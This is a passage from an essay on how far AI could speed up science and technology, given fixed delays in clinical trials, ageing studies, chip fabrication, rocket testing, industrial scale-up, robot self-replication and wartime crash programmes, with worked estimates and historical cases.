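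If the laboratory with only the papers needed about as many attempts as the other, unwritten knowledge would no longer matter much. If it succeeded but needed ten times as many, forecasters could estimate the delay by multiplying the extra attempts by the time each takes. The delay could be a few days for a chemical reaction and years for a technique that involves breeding animals. Unwritten knowledge would be a true barrier only if that laboratory kept failing at techniques the other had mastered.

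A cheaper first step would be to repeat the novice trial with current models that receive camera video of each participant's hands, and to add a group with a human teacher. The gap between the teacher's group and the AI group would show how much practical knowledge the models still lack. The tasks would have to be easier or the groups much larger, because nine successes among 153 people are too few to show a difference.

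## Clinical trials, ageing and other processes that take a fixed time

Medicine is the hardest case for anyone who expects AI to greatly speed up science, because laboratories can film their techniques and buy more robots but can't make a patient's disease progress faster. Medicine is also the subject of Amodei's forecast.

A company that wants to sell a new drug normally tests it on people in three phases. The table gives typical figures that AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can be sold in the US.

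| Phase | Main question | People | Duration | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the rates in the last column suggests that about 6% of drugs get through. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story from October 2026, puts the approval rate at about 12%. The difference probably comes from Phase 3, where Asimov Press gives an average success rate of 57.8%, which would raise the total to about 13%.

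### Patients, paperwork and biology

Biology accounts for only part of the time a clinical trial takes. Researchers also have to find people who have the disease, meet the entry rules and agree to take part, and they need contracts, ethics approval and the regulator's permission.

The Swiss drug company Novartis began a trial of its heart drug pelacarsen in late 2019 and took more than two years to recruit about 8,300 people. It then had to wait until enough of them had heart attacks or strokes to measure the drug's effect. Novartis had planned to have results in 2025, but these events came more slowly than expected, and it announced the outcome only in September 2026.

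AI could probably shorten recruitment considerably, since only about 7% of American adults with cancer join a treatment trial. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), fears that companies will use AI for easy jobs such as statistics and medical writing, and not for opening hundreds of hospital sites and enrolling patients. That may be true of 2026, but negotiating with a thousand hospitals at once is mostly cognitive labour, which a much more capable AI could do if the hospitals answered quickly.

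American regulators are trying to reduce administrative delays in drug trials. The FDA wants to watch the main results of some trials as they come in, which could remove the usual pause between phases. Its chief AI officer said this could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the agency opened a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions to begin human testing sooner. Australia already lets most early trials start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. Industry leaders told Asimov Press that patients there get their first dose about twice as fast as in the United States.

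None of this shortens the time that biological processes take. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* argues that the agency should go further and accept earlier measurements for diseases that progress slowly.

### How many heart attacks a trial needs

Suppose a drug cuts heart attacks by 30%, and 2% of the people in its trial have one each year. Researchers can't judge the drug from a handful of heart attacks, because chance alone could easily put more of them in one group. The number of events they need, with equal groups, is about

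*d* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, here 0.7. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The answer is about 247 events. At 2% a year, that takes some 12,300 person-years.

A trial could expect about the same number of events from following 12,300 people for one year, 49,000 for three months or 4.5 million for one day. The shorter trials would work as well only if the drug acted at once. Statins, which lower cholesterol, cut heart attacks and strokes by roughly a tenth in the first year and by about a quarter in each later year. Detecting a 10% cut takes about 2,800 events, against 380 for a 25% cut, so a short trial would need over seven times as many.

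A stronger drug needs far fewer events. One that cut heart attacks by 60% would need 37, or about 1,900 person-years. This is the best support for Amodei's argument that very effective drugs would get through trials quickly. But trials must also look for harm, and international guidelines for long-term medicines ask companies to test them on at least 1,500 people, 100 of them for a year, so even a nearly perfect drug of this kind needs a year of testing.

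To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, researchers must treat about 30,000 people. If a side effect takes a decade to appear, treating more people won't reveal it sooner. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriage. Doctors did not link it until 1971 to a rare vaginal cancer that appeared in some of the women's daughters, mostly in their teens and early twenties.

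### The fastest large trial

The British RECOVERY trial shows how short the delays in a clinical trial can be, apart from the wait for patients' outcomes. In March 2020 researchers at Oxford went from a draft plan for testing Covid treatments to the first patient in nine days, with the usual ethical and regulatory approvals. Doctors in 176 hospitals enrolled patients through a short online form. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, and the researchers took much of their data from existing health records.

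On 16 June 2020 the RECOVERY trial's investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved the lives of some patients hospitalised with Covid-19. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given it died, against 41.4% of the others. Across all patients it cut the death rate by about 17%, an effect that takes roughly 900 deaths to detect. About a quarter of the patients died within 28 days, so 3,600 patients were enough. In a disease that killed 2% of patients a year, detecting the same effect would have taken 45,000 person-years of follow-up.

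Much of RECOVERY's speed therefore came from the nature of the disease. Doctors also already knew the side effects of dexamethasone, which was about sixty years old. The nine-day start is the part most likely to carry over to other trials, and it required no AI, only regulators and hospitals that treated the trial as urgent.

### Quick measurements in place of slow outcomes

Researchers can avoid a long wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. This has worked especially well for HIV. Since the late 1990s, HIV drug trials have measured the amount of virus in the blood after 24 or 48 weeks instead of waiting for patients to develop AIDS or die.

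A surrogate can also mislead badly. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, assuming that improving this surrogate would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave the drugs to every patient and kept only those whose extra beats fell sharply. Of these, 755 then received one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 people on the drugs had died, against 26 on the placebo.

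The usual explanation is that the drugs also slowed electrical signals in damaged heart muscle, which can set off a fatal rhythm. Extra beats were a real sign of danger, but counting them missed the drugs' other effects on the heart. A cleverer analyst might have suspected such effects, but could not have worked out how many people would die from the evidence on extra beats alone.

Pelacarsen is a recent, less deadly case. It lowers the blood level of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, and people who inherit high levels of it have more heart attacks. But Beasley (2026) reports in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* that the drug did not reduce major heart attacks or strokes.

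Researchers can trust a surrogate only after many trials have measured both it and the slow outcome it stands in for. Shaywitz (2026) argues in *AI in Drug R&D* that few companies want to pay for this work. A company can profit from a molecule it owns, but a proven surrogate also helps its competitors.

In trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, researchers usually wait for fractures to occur. These trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. A scan can measure bone density quickly, but it took researchers twelve years to get bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures. Asimov Press attributes the delay mainly to trial data scattered among companies, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, rather than to scientific difficulty. The researchers relied largely on trials that had already finished, so an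 AI with access to all the records might have done the analysis in days.

### Whether better drugs would clear the queue

The strongest case for a large speed-up in medicine is that better drug candidates would mean fewer failed trials. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and chance of success across drug development. They found that raising the chance of success mattered most, especially around Phase 2. Most AI work is on earlier steps, such as finding molecules that stick to a target, because the data there are plentiful. Bender and colleagues call the clinical evidence for AI so far "disappointingly limited".

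If 70%, 33% and 58% of drugs pass Phases 1, 2 and 3 respectively, then of 100 drugs that enter trials, 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3 and 13 succeed. If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate, 46 would reach Phase 3 and 27 would succeed. Approvals would double, but so would the number of large Phase 3 trials. To get the same number of approvals as before, companies could run half as many Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials, but they would need just as many Phase 3 trials, which are slow and expensive.

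If instead 90% of drugs passed each phase, 73 out of 100 would succeed. If researchers tested one drug at a time for a disease, and each attempt took six years, the average wait for a success would fall from about 45 years to about 8. Companies usually test several drugs at once, so the wait would actually fall by less. Each successful drug would still take six years.

Choosing better drugs hasn't shortened trials for osteoporosis, which already has an unusually good animal test. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for the disease succeed. But only two drugs are in late-stage development, according to Asimov Press, because proving that a drug prevents fractures costs too much. Private funders spend more on diseases where trials give answers quickly. A 2015 study found that blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts surrogate endpoints,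 attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours.

AI-designed drugs have so far done better than usual in Phase 1 trials but not in Phase 2. A Boston Consulting Group analysis covered about two dozen, and 80% to 90% passed Phase 1. ProMarket compares this with a historical rate of about half, though the FDA's figure is 70%. About 40% succeeded in Phase 2, which is typical. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, concludes that AI makes better molecules but hasn't shown that it can pick better targets. That is plausible, but only ten of the drugs had finished Phase 2 and four had succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

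One of the more promising results is for rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Over 12 weeks, patients taking it could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to IntuitionLabs. The company has planned a larger trial of 320 patients. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, for psoriasis, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute how much AI contributed to its discovery.

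Meanwhile, the number of drug candidates is growing. In an October 2026 essay described by Pearlman, the biotechnology investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. He expects them to compete for patients and safety-testing laboratories, and thinks the crowding will reduce the industry's productivity for three to five years before it improves. Patients may still benefit, since a crowded field could produce the best drug.

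Novartis's chief executive expects AI to shorten drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to a November headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*. That would make development 1.5 times as fast. Fiona Marshall, who runs the company's biomedical research, told Fortune (2026) that AI might eventually save five years of discovery but couldn't bypass human safety trials.

### Simulated patients

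Some companies are trying to simulate trials on virtual patients. In July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials before the results were out. By October it had been right about five of six. For example, it correctly predicted that del-desiran, Novartis's drug for a rare muscle disease, would fail. The failure surprised investors and cut Novartis's value by $30 billion.

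Publishing forecasts in advance makes this far better evidence than testing a model on old trials. But tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time. The one wrong forecast was for pelacarsen, which BioinvestGPT expected to work. Its co-founder said the model had got the mechanism wrong by ignoring inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein(a) particle. Fusion simulations failed in a similar way before 2012, because they left out details that mattered.

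Suppose a simulator really were right five times in six, for good and bad drugs alike, and 58 of 100 drugs entering Phase 3 worked. It would pass 48 of the good drugs and 7 of the bad ones. If companies tested only those 55, 87% would succeed. Companies would avoid 45 large trials but lose 10 drugs that work. Diana Gallagher of Biogen, whose lupus drug BioinvestGPT predicts will fail, points out that models trained on a history of failures may tend to predict failure. They could therefore discard the very drugs that differ from past ones.

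Atlas Bio, a Swiss start-up, has raised $12.5 million to simulate drug responses and replace parts of clinical development (Eeckhout, 2026, *Atlas Bio launches with $12.5M to eliminate animal testing*). Experts, including the chief medical officer of a company that sells such simulations, told Reuters that trials on people would always be necessary. A simulated trial takes a month or less, so for now companies mainly use simulations to help choose which real trials to run.

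### Growth and ageing

Some treatments are meant to change how the body develops, so researchers have to wait to see the result. In a British trial called LEAP, 640 babies at high risk of peanut allergy either ate peanut regularly or avoided it until they were five. By then 3.2% of those who ate it were allergic, compared with 17.2% of those who avoided it. The effect was so large that a small trial was enough, but the researchers still had to wait for the children to grow. They could perhaps have tested the children at two or three, but they would not have known how many allergies would appear or disappear later.

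Studies of ageing take longer still. Laboratory mice live about two and a half years, so a study of their whole lives takes about three years. In 2009 an American programme reported that rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, lengthened mouse lives by 9% in males and 14% in females, measured at the age by which 90% had died. The researchers had planned to start with young mice, but had trouble making a feed that kept the drug stable, so they began when the mice were 600 days old. The result showed that a drug can work even when started late in life, which allows shorter studies.

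People pose a harder problem. In rich countries the risk of death doubles about every eight years of adult life. If a drug slows ageing by a share *c*, then after *t* years

risk with the drug / risk without it = 2^(−*c* × *t* / 8)

With *c* at 20%, the risk is 1.7% lower after one year and 16% lower after ten. The benefit starts near zero and grows, so a short trial misses most of it. The table uses the events formula to estimate how many 70-year-olds a trial would need to detect a reduction in deaths, if their risk of death starts at 2% a year.

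| Length of trial | Drug slows ageing by a fifth | Drug slows ageing by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 million | 3 million |
| 3 years | 640,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 years | 120,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 years | 12,000 | 2,000 |

Halving the length of the trial requires about ten times as many people. A treatment that repaired existing damage, as the blogger who replied to Kelly proposed, could be much quicker to test. If it cut deaths by 30% straight away, a one-year trial with 12,300 people would be enough.

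Researchers hope to avoid counting deaths by measuring biological age, meaning how old a body seems from its chemistry. In 2013 Steve Horvath built a "clock" that estimates a person's age from chemical tags at 353 places on human DNA, with a typical error of under four years. But a clock that estimates age well may not respond correctly to a drug. In a two-year American trial of 220 adults, some ate normally while the rest tried to cut their calories by a quarter and managed about half of that. By one clock, eating less seemed to slow ageing by 2% to 3%, while two others showed no clear change. The trial was far too small for death counts to settle which clock was right.

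### The shortest time for an ageing drug

If a drug slowed ageing by half, researchers could in principle show in about four years that it saved lives, with three years of follow-up in 100,000 people and perhaps another year for early safety tests, recruitment and analysis. The RECOVERY trial enrolled 11,000 patients in under three months in one country, though healthy volunteers are harder to recruit than people already in hospital. For a drug that slowed ageing by a fifth, the total would be about six years, with 120,000 people. These estimates assume that the first drug works and that the trial starts at the right dose. They also apply only to people in their seventies, and such a trial would not show whether a forty-year-old could safely take the drug for decades.

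AI could shorten such a trial most by finding a stronger drug, because doubling the effect cuts the number of people needed to a quarter. Researchers could also recruit older people. At 86 the risk of death is about four times as high as at 70, so a five-year trial of the weaker drug would need about 40,000 people instead of 120,000. Or they could count serious illnesses as well as deaths. The planners of TAME, a proposed American trial of the diabetes drug metformin, want to follow 3,000 people for six years and count heart disease, cancer, dementia and death together. They have struggled for years to raise the money, partly because metformin is off patent and no company would profit much.

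A reliable ageing clock would save the most time. Researchers could look for one without a new trial by measuring DNA in stored blood from old trials of drugs whose effect on deaths is already known. If changes in a clock matched changes in deaths across dozens of those trials, regulators might accept it as evidence that an ageing drug works, and the main trial might then take one year. But the old trials tested drugs for particular diseases, and a drug meant to slow ageing in a new way could change the clock without saving lives. Doctors would therefore have to keep counting deaths among its users for years after it went on sale.

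## Building, testing and scaling up hardware

Machines don't need years of follow-up the way patients do, but engineers have to build one before they can test it. They work in a design-build-test cycle, using the results from each version to design the next. AI can speed up design directly, but it can speed up building and testing only by changing how people and machines do the physical work.

### Chips, rockets and cars

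A leading-edge chip is a stack of about 80 patterned layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it, etch it and clean it, for a total of more than a thousand steps. Each layer sits on the one below, so a factory can't make them in parallel. A common rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per layer, or 80 to 120 days per wafer, and packaging and testing the chips can add six weeks. Wafers spend much of their time in the factory waiting for machines. Factories can get a few urgent wafers through in roughly half the time by moving them to the front of every queue, but that delays all the others.

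Chip engineers can avoid some full production runs. They pause some wafers partway through production, so that if a fault is only in the wiring, they can finish those wafers with corrected upper layers. To develop a new manufacturing process, they run wafers with only the layers they want to study. Even so, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading-edge chips, took two to three years to move from each generation to the next, beginning volume production of its 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre chips in 2020, 2022 and 2025.

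Rockets have fewer steps that must follow one another, but each test uses up a large machine. SpaceX flew Starship, a giant rocket whose two stages are both meant to land and fly again, 15 times between April 2023 and November 2026. The gaps between flights averaged 93 days and ranged from 37 to 221. The first flight wrecked the launch pad, and the second came 212 days later. The longest gap ended in May 2026 with a new version of the rocket and a new pad (WNYC, *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight*, 2026). The next three gaps were 63, 66 and 46 days.

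SpaceX keeps the gaps between test flights short by building several rockets at once, so the next one is often nearly complete when the last one flies. Some lessons therefore come too late for the next rocket. In January and March 2025, two upper stages in a row failed while climbing to space, although SpaceX traced the failures to different causes. An AI might find such a cause in the sensor data within hours, but technicians would still have to open up a finished rocket and change its pipes.

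The best evidence that companies can shorten a development cycle by reorganising comes from cars. In 2024 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that Chinese makers of electric cars developed a new model in about 20 months, against about 40 for older manufacturers. The Chinese companies overlap stages that others run in sequence, share parts between models, work longer hours, and fix some faults after launch by updating the software. They still have to cut steel dies for the body panels, crash prototypes, and drive them in extreme heat and cold. The cold tests need a winter, though carmakers that miss the one in northern Sweden can test in New Zealand.

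The table shows the effect of making design instant. The total for cars is AlixPartners' estimate, but the split between design and physical work is a rough assumption.

| Product | Design | Making and testing | Speed-up if design took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chip, two versions | 24 months | 10 months | 3.4 |
| Car, older manufacturer | 28 months | 12 months | 3.3 |
| Car, fast Chinese manufacturer | 8 months | 12 months | 1.7 |
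| Starship, from one flight to the next | overlaps with building | about 2 months | about 1 |

AI would help the best-organised companies least, because they have already eliminated much of the waiting that better planning can remove. For Starship, better thinking would barely shorten the time between flights, and would help mainly by reducing the number of flights needed.

### Many quick failures or one careful success

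SpaceX accepts failures in order to learn from them. On Starship's 14th flight, in September 2026, it deliberately ran the booster's main tank out of liquid oxygen to test its limits (David, *SpaceX Report*, 2026). On the next flight, SpaceX planned to catch both stages with the arms of the launch tower. The booster was diverted after the stages separated and came down in the sea (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). But after a 22.5-hour flight, the tower caught the upper stage for the first time (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026).

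This strategy isn't always quick. Flying's *Starship's 11th Test Flight Marks New Era for SpaceX Rocket* reports that SpaceX had hoped to make that catch as early as May 2025, a year and a half before it did.

The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where nobody could repair it, and the failure of any one of 344 parts or steps could have ruined the mission. In the late 1990s NASA hoped to launch it in 2007. It launched on Christmas Day 2021, after about $10 billion of spending, and all those parts and steps worked.

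The builders of the James Webb Space Telescope tested its optics in a giant cold vacuum chamber for about 100 days. A separate noise test shook screws loose from the cover of its sunshield. An independent review in 2018 concluded that avoidable human errors, such as cleaning valves with the wrong solvent, had delayed the project by about 18 months and added about $600 million to its cost. An AI that checked every instruction would presumably have prevented some of these errors, but the chamber tests would have taken just as long.

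Abundant AI reasoning helps engineers whether they design carefully before building or build quickly and learn from failures. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, a team needs 1/*p* attempts on average. At Starship's average gap of 93 days between flights, raising *p* from 10% to 30% would cut the average wait for a success from about 930 days to 310. Once *p* is close to 1, one careful attempt is usually enough. Abundant reasoning should therefore shift engineers towards careful design when most faults are careless mistakes or follow from known physics. Building quickly and learning from failures remains better when nobody knows what will break and a broken machine hurts no one.

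These cases can be hard to tell apart beforehand. In August 2008 SpaceX's small Falcon 1 rocket failed for the third time. A little leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second after they separated. Air pressure had hidden this thrust in ground tests, and it mattered only in near-vacuum. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation, and the next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later. The physics was simple enough that a better thinker might have predicted the problem, but the company's engineers found it only by flying.

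### From the beaker to the plant

A working prototype is often only the first step, because a process that works in a beaker can fail in a factory. One reason is that large tanks are harder to cool. A 10,000-litre tank holds 10,000 times as much as a one-litre flask of the same shape, but has only about 464 times the wall area. The reaction makes heat throughout the liquid and loses it through the walls, so each litre in the tank has about 1/22 as much wall to cool it. A reaction that stays lukewarm in the flask may overheat or explode in the tank.

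Mixing gets harder too. To mix the tank as quickly as the flask, the paddle must turn at the same rate, which takes about 464 times as much power per litre. Plants therefore mix more slowly, and fast reactions produce unwanted by-products where an ingredient hasn't spread evenly. Plants also use lower-purity ingredients than laboratories do and reuse their solvents, so traces of contamination build up.

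Large products also have more room for flaws. If a coating has on average *D* flaws per square centimetre, the chance that a piece of area *A* has none is

*Y* = *e*^(−*D* × *A*)

If flaws occur on average once per 100 square centimetres, 99.9% of laboratory samples measuring 0.1 square centimetres have none, while a one-square-metre panel has about 100. Manufacturers can tolerate some flaws, but a laboratory could make thousands of samples without learning which flaws matter.

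An AI could predict much of the trouble with heat and mixing because chemical engineers already have the equations. Contamination and flaws are harder to predict because they depend on details of the plant that nobody has measured. Engineers can also avoid scaling up by building a thousand small reactors instead of one large one. That takes more equipment and more people to tend it, so it would become more attractive if robots did the work.

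The lithium-ion battery took about 15 years to get from the laboratory to the shops. Stanley Whittingham described a rechargeable lithium battery at Exxon in 1976, and John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a better positive electrode in 1980. In Japan in 1985, Akira Yoshino built a safer prototype by replacing the lithium metal in one electrode with carbon, and Sony began selling the batteries in 1991. Moli Energy, a Canadian company, kept the lithium metal, and in 1989 some of its batteries caught fire in Japanese mobile phones. The recall ruined the company. Lithium metal grows needles as a battery is repeatedly charged, until one causes a short circuit, so testing a new battery once does not reveal the danger.

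Making batteries is difficult even with an established recipe. Northvolt, a Swedish company founded in 2016, made its first cell at its main factory in December 2021. In 2023 the factory produced less than 1% of its designed annual capacity, and the company filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. Northvolt had financial and management problems as well as technical ones, so its failure doesn't clearly demonstrate a physical limit. But Asian manufacturers had been making similar cells for decades, and Northvolt still couldn't match their output by building a similar plant.

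In 2009 Tsutomu Miyasaka's group in Japan made a solar cell that used perovskite, a cheap crystal, in place of silicon. It turned 3.8% of sunlight into electricity and lasted only minutes. Solid versions reached about 10% in 2012, and the best laboratory cells now reach about 27%, though most record cells are no bigger than a fingernail. Moisture, heat and light all damage the crystal. One standard test keeps a panel at 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, so testing each improved recipe this way takes another six weeks. Oxford PV, founded in 2010, shipped its first commercial panels, which layer perovskite on silicon, in September 2024, 15 years after Miyasaka's cell.

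New materials and energy technologies typically take a decade or more to come into use. The 2011 American government paper that launched the Materials Genome Initiative put the time from first research to first use at 10 to 20 years for new classes of materials. In 2018 Robert Gross and colleagues found that energy technologies had taken between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use, although that includes the time buyers took to adopt them.

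The exceptions mostly used equipment that already existed. Doctors were taking X-ray pictures within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement in the winter of 1895, because many physics laboratories already had the glass tubes they needed. Physicists discovered in 1988 that very thin magnetic layers can change their electrical resistance sharply, and IBM was selling hard disks that relied on the effect in 1997. Disk makers could deposit the layers with machines like those they already used. An AI could look for designs that suit existing factories, which would skip much of the scale-up at low cost.

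Selling to early customers also helps producers improve a technology. Vernon, in *The Marginal Energy Source's Past*, describes how coal and oil producers improved their methods while selling fuel for heating and lamps, before other uses became affordable. Sony similarly sold its first lithium-ion batteries to camcorder buyers, who would pay a high price for a light battery.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for one fell by about 20%. This pattern, now called Wright's law, holds roughly for many products. After *n* doublings of total output,

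cost = starting cost × (1 − *ℓ*)^*n*

where *ℓ* is the share by which cost falls with each doubling. Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), a blog, gives 10% to 20% as typical and 20% or more for solar panels. The table shows how much total output must grow to cut the cost to a tenth.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 3.8 million times |
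| 20% | 10.3 | 1,300 times |
| 30% | 6.5 | 88 times |

If production volume itself drives the cost declines described by Wright's law, extra thinking can't make a new machine cheap until factories have made a great many of them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is a price drop of about 27% per doubling of capacity, spread over almost half a century.

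But we can't tell from the historical record whether higher volume caused costs to fall, because output and research spending both rose over time. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than assuming a steady yearly fall. In 2018 Jessika Trancik's group at MIT attributed most of the fall in solar prices between 1980 and 2012 to research, though economies of scale mattered more after 2001. More thinking could therefore cut costs faster than the past trend suggests.

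Some lessons depend on volume. A manufacturer can't count on seeing a fault that affects one battery in ten million until it has made about 30 million. Wright's law is best understood as a mixture of learning that requires volume and learning that doesn't, and nobody has measured how much each contributes in an industry where thinking is abundant.

### Robots that build robots

If volume is the limit, progress depends on how fast volume can grow. People who expect very rapid progress argue that once AI can control robots as well as people control their hands, robots could build more robots, factories and test rigs. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade, think industrial output could then double every few years or even months, and at its peak perhaps every few days or weeks. They base the last figure on how fast living things reproduce, since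 fruit fly populations, for example, can double in days. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence on their own, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates that if American manufacturers made only more buildings and machines, the first doubling of their stock would take about two years. This is because they produce about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. AI might cut the time to about one year by directing the work better. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

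The estimate also includes a faster calculation, in which a $100,000 robot that did the work of six labourers could earn its own cost in about five months. It also gives a reason to doubt that pace. Doubling in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, and companies now take one or two years to build one.

The number of robots would grow faster as they became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took one year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the doubling time would fall below a week within six years. This calculation assumes that no fixed delays slow production.

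In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts from the American government's records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, most recently compiled for 2017. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Growth would start more slowly, with electricity output taking about four years to double the first time. This growth would require no new science, but it would require robots able to do nearly all physical work, which don't exist yet.

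### A solar industry that doubles in weeks

*The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives Binder's estimate for a solar panel design that nobody has built. Any energy industry must first produce the energy needed to build its own replacement, which limits how fast it can grow. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder's panel would last one year. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, containing two perovskite layers that are each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would roll it out and staple it to the ground.

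With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about 0.90 megajoules of energy to build for each watt it delivers on average. A watt running for a day supplies 0.0864 megajoules, so the system repays its energy in 0.90/0.0864, or 10.4, days. Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories, and gets a growth rate per day, *λ*, from

*λ* × (10.4 + 154 × *λ*) = 1

The second term grows with *λ* because in a fast-growing economy the factories are young and have had little time to produce as much as went into building them. The solution is growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days, which becomes 16 days with construction and processing delays. For comparison, Penn State's *Exponential Growth of Solar and Impact* says the world's installed solar capacity was doubling about every two years.

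The result depends surprisingly little on some of its weakest assumptions. The factory sizes are estimates by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, and real factories may need to be far heavier. But even if they took ten times as much energy to build, the formula would still give a doubling every 31 days before accounting for delays. The panel takes only about a sixth of the energy, so doubling the energy needed to make it would lengthen the payback from 10.4 days to about 12. Robots already do some of the installation. MIT's *Making solar projects cheaper and faster* describes portable factories that assemble sections of solar farm, which a robotic vehicle then puts in place.

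Chips are a bigger problem, because time matters more than energy in making them. An economy that doubles every 16 days grows 76-fold in 100 days, roughly the time a leading-edge wafer spends in the factory. If robots and machines normally needed 1% of output for their chips, the economy would have to put 76% of its current output into chips for machines built 100 days later. Simpler chips with 30 layers take 30 to 45 days, which would reduce that share to 4–7%. For an economy that doubles once a year, the delay hardly matters. Binder acknowledges that chips and robots might limit growth more tightly than energy does.

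By Binder's figures, iodine and caesium would also run short quickly, with known reserves lasting until the system reached about 100 terawatts. An industry at about 18 terawatts, today's world power use, would get there in two and a half more doublings, or 40 days. Binder suggests taking iodine from seawater and finding a design without caesium, but both would need development.

The design also assumes decades of engineering progress. Researchers have shown that one of the battery's catalysts lasts hundreds of hours, but it must last about 8,760 hours, or one year. Proving that the film survives a year outdoors will take a year, unless a faster test turns out to be reliable. Binder's doubling time applies only once this development is finished. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, argued more broadly that the analyses show an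 industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

Faster copying would help research mainly by providing more test rigs, which shorten the queues but not the tests.

### Where a shorter cycle would show up

Chips are a good test of whether AI can speed up physical work as well as design, because AI tools already do much of the design and companies record when each wafer enters and leaves the factory. If AI took over nearly all the design but the time from finished design to tested chip stayed at about five months, only the design stage would have sped up. If that time fell towards the few weeks that machines spend working on a wafer, better planning would be shortening the physical stage too. The number of versions needed before a chip works matters just as much, since going from two to one would halve the factory time.

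For self-expanding industry, the most useful experiment would be to build a small factory that tried to make its own robots and machines. Its owners would publish the share of its parts it made, which parts it had to import, and how long it took to double. A factory that made 95% of its own parts but imported its chips would still have to order the chips months in advance. Anyone could test the most doubtful part of Binder's design by stapling a few square metres of perovskite film to the ground and measuring its output for a year.

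## How fast the quickest wartime and emergency programmes went

A few times in the past century, governments have wanted a new technology so badly that money hardly mattered. How quickly they got it is some of the best evidence on how fast the physical world allows technology to advance, because most forecasts of very fast progress, including Binder's solar industry, are calculations about efforts nobody has made.

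### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin found in December 1938 that uranium hit by neutrons produces barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, two physicists outside Germany, soon worked out that the neutrons were splitting the uranium atoms. The United States set up its first uranium committee in October 1939 and opened its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in March 1943, according to AIP's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*. Work could have gone faster for much of that time, because President Roosevelt approved a full-scale programme only in January 1942.

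When Los Alamos opened, its physicists had no experimental proof that a bomb would work. *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the laboratory's official history, says that in April 1943 nobody had measured how many neutrons an atom releases when a fast neutron splits it. That July, physicists used less than a fifth of a milligram of plutonium to show that plutonium releases more neutrons than uranium does.

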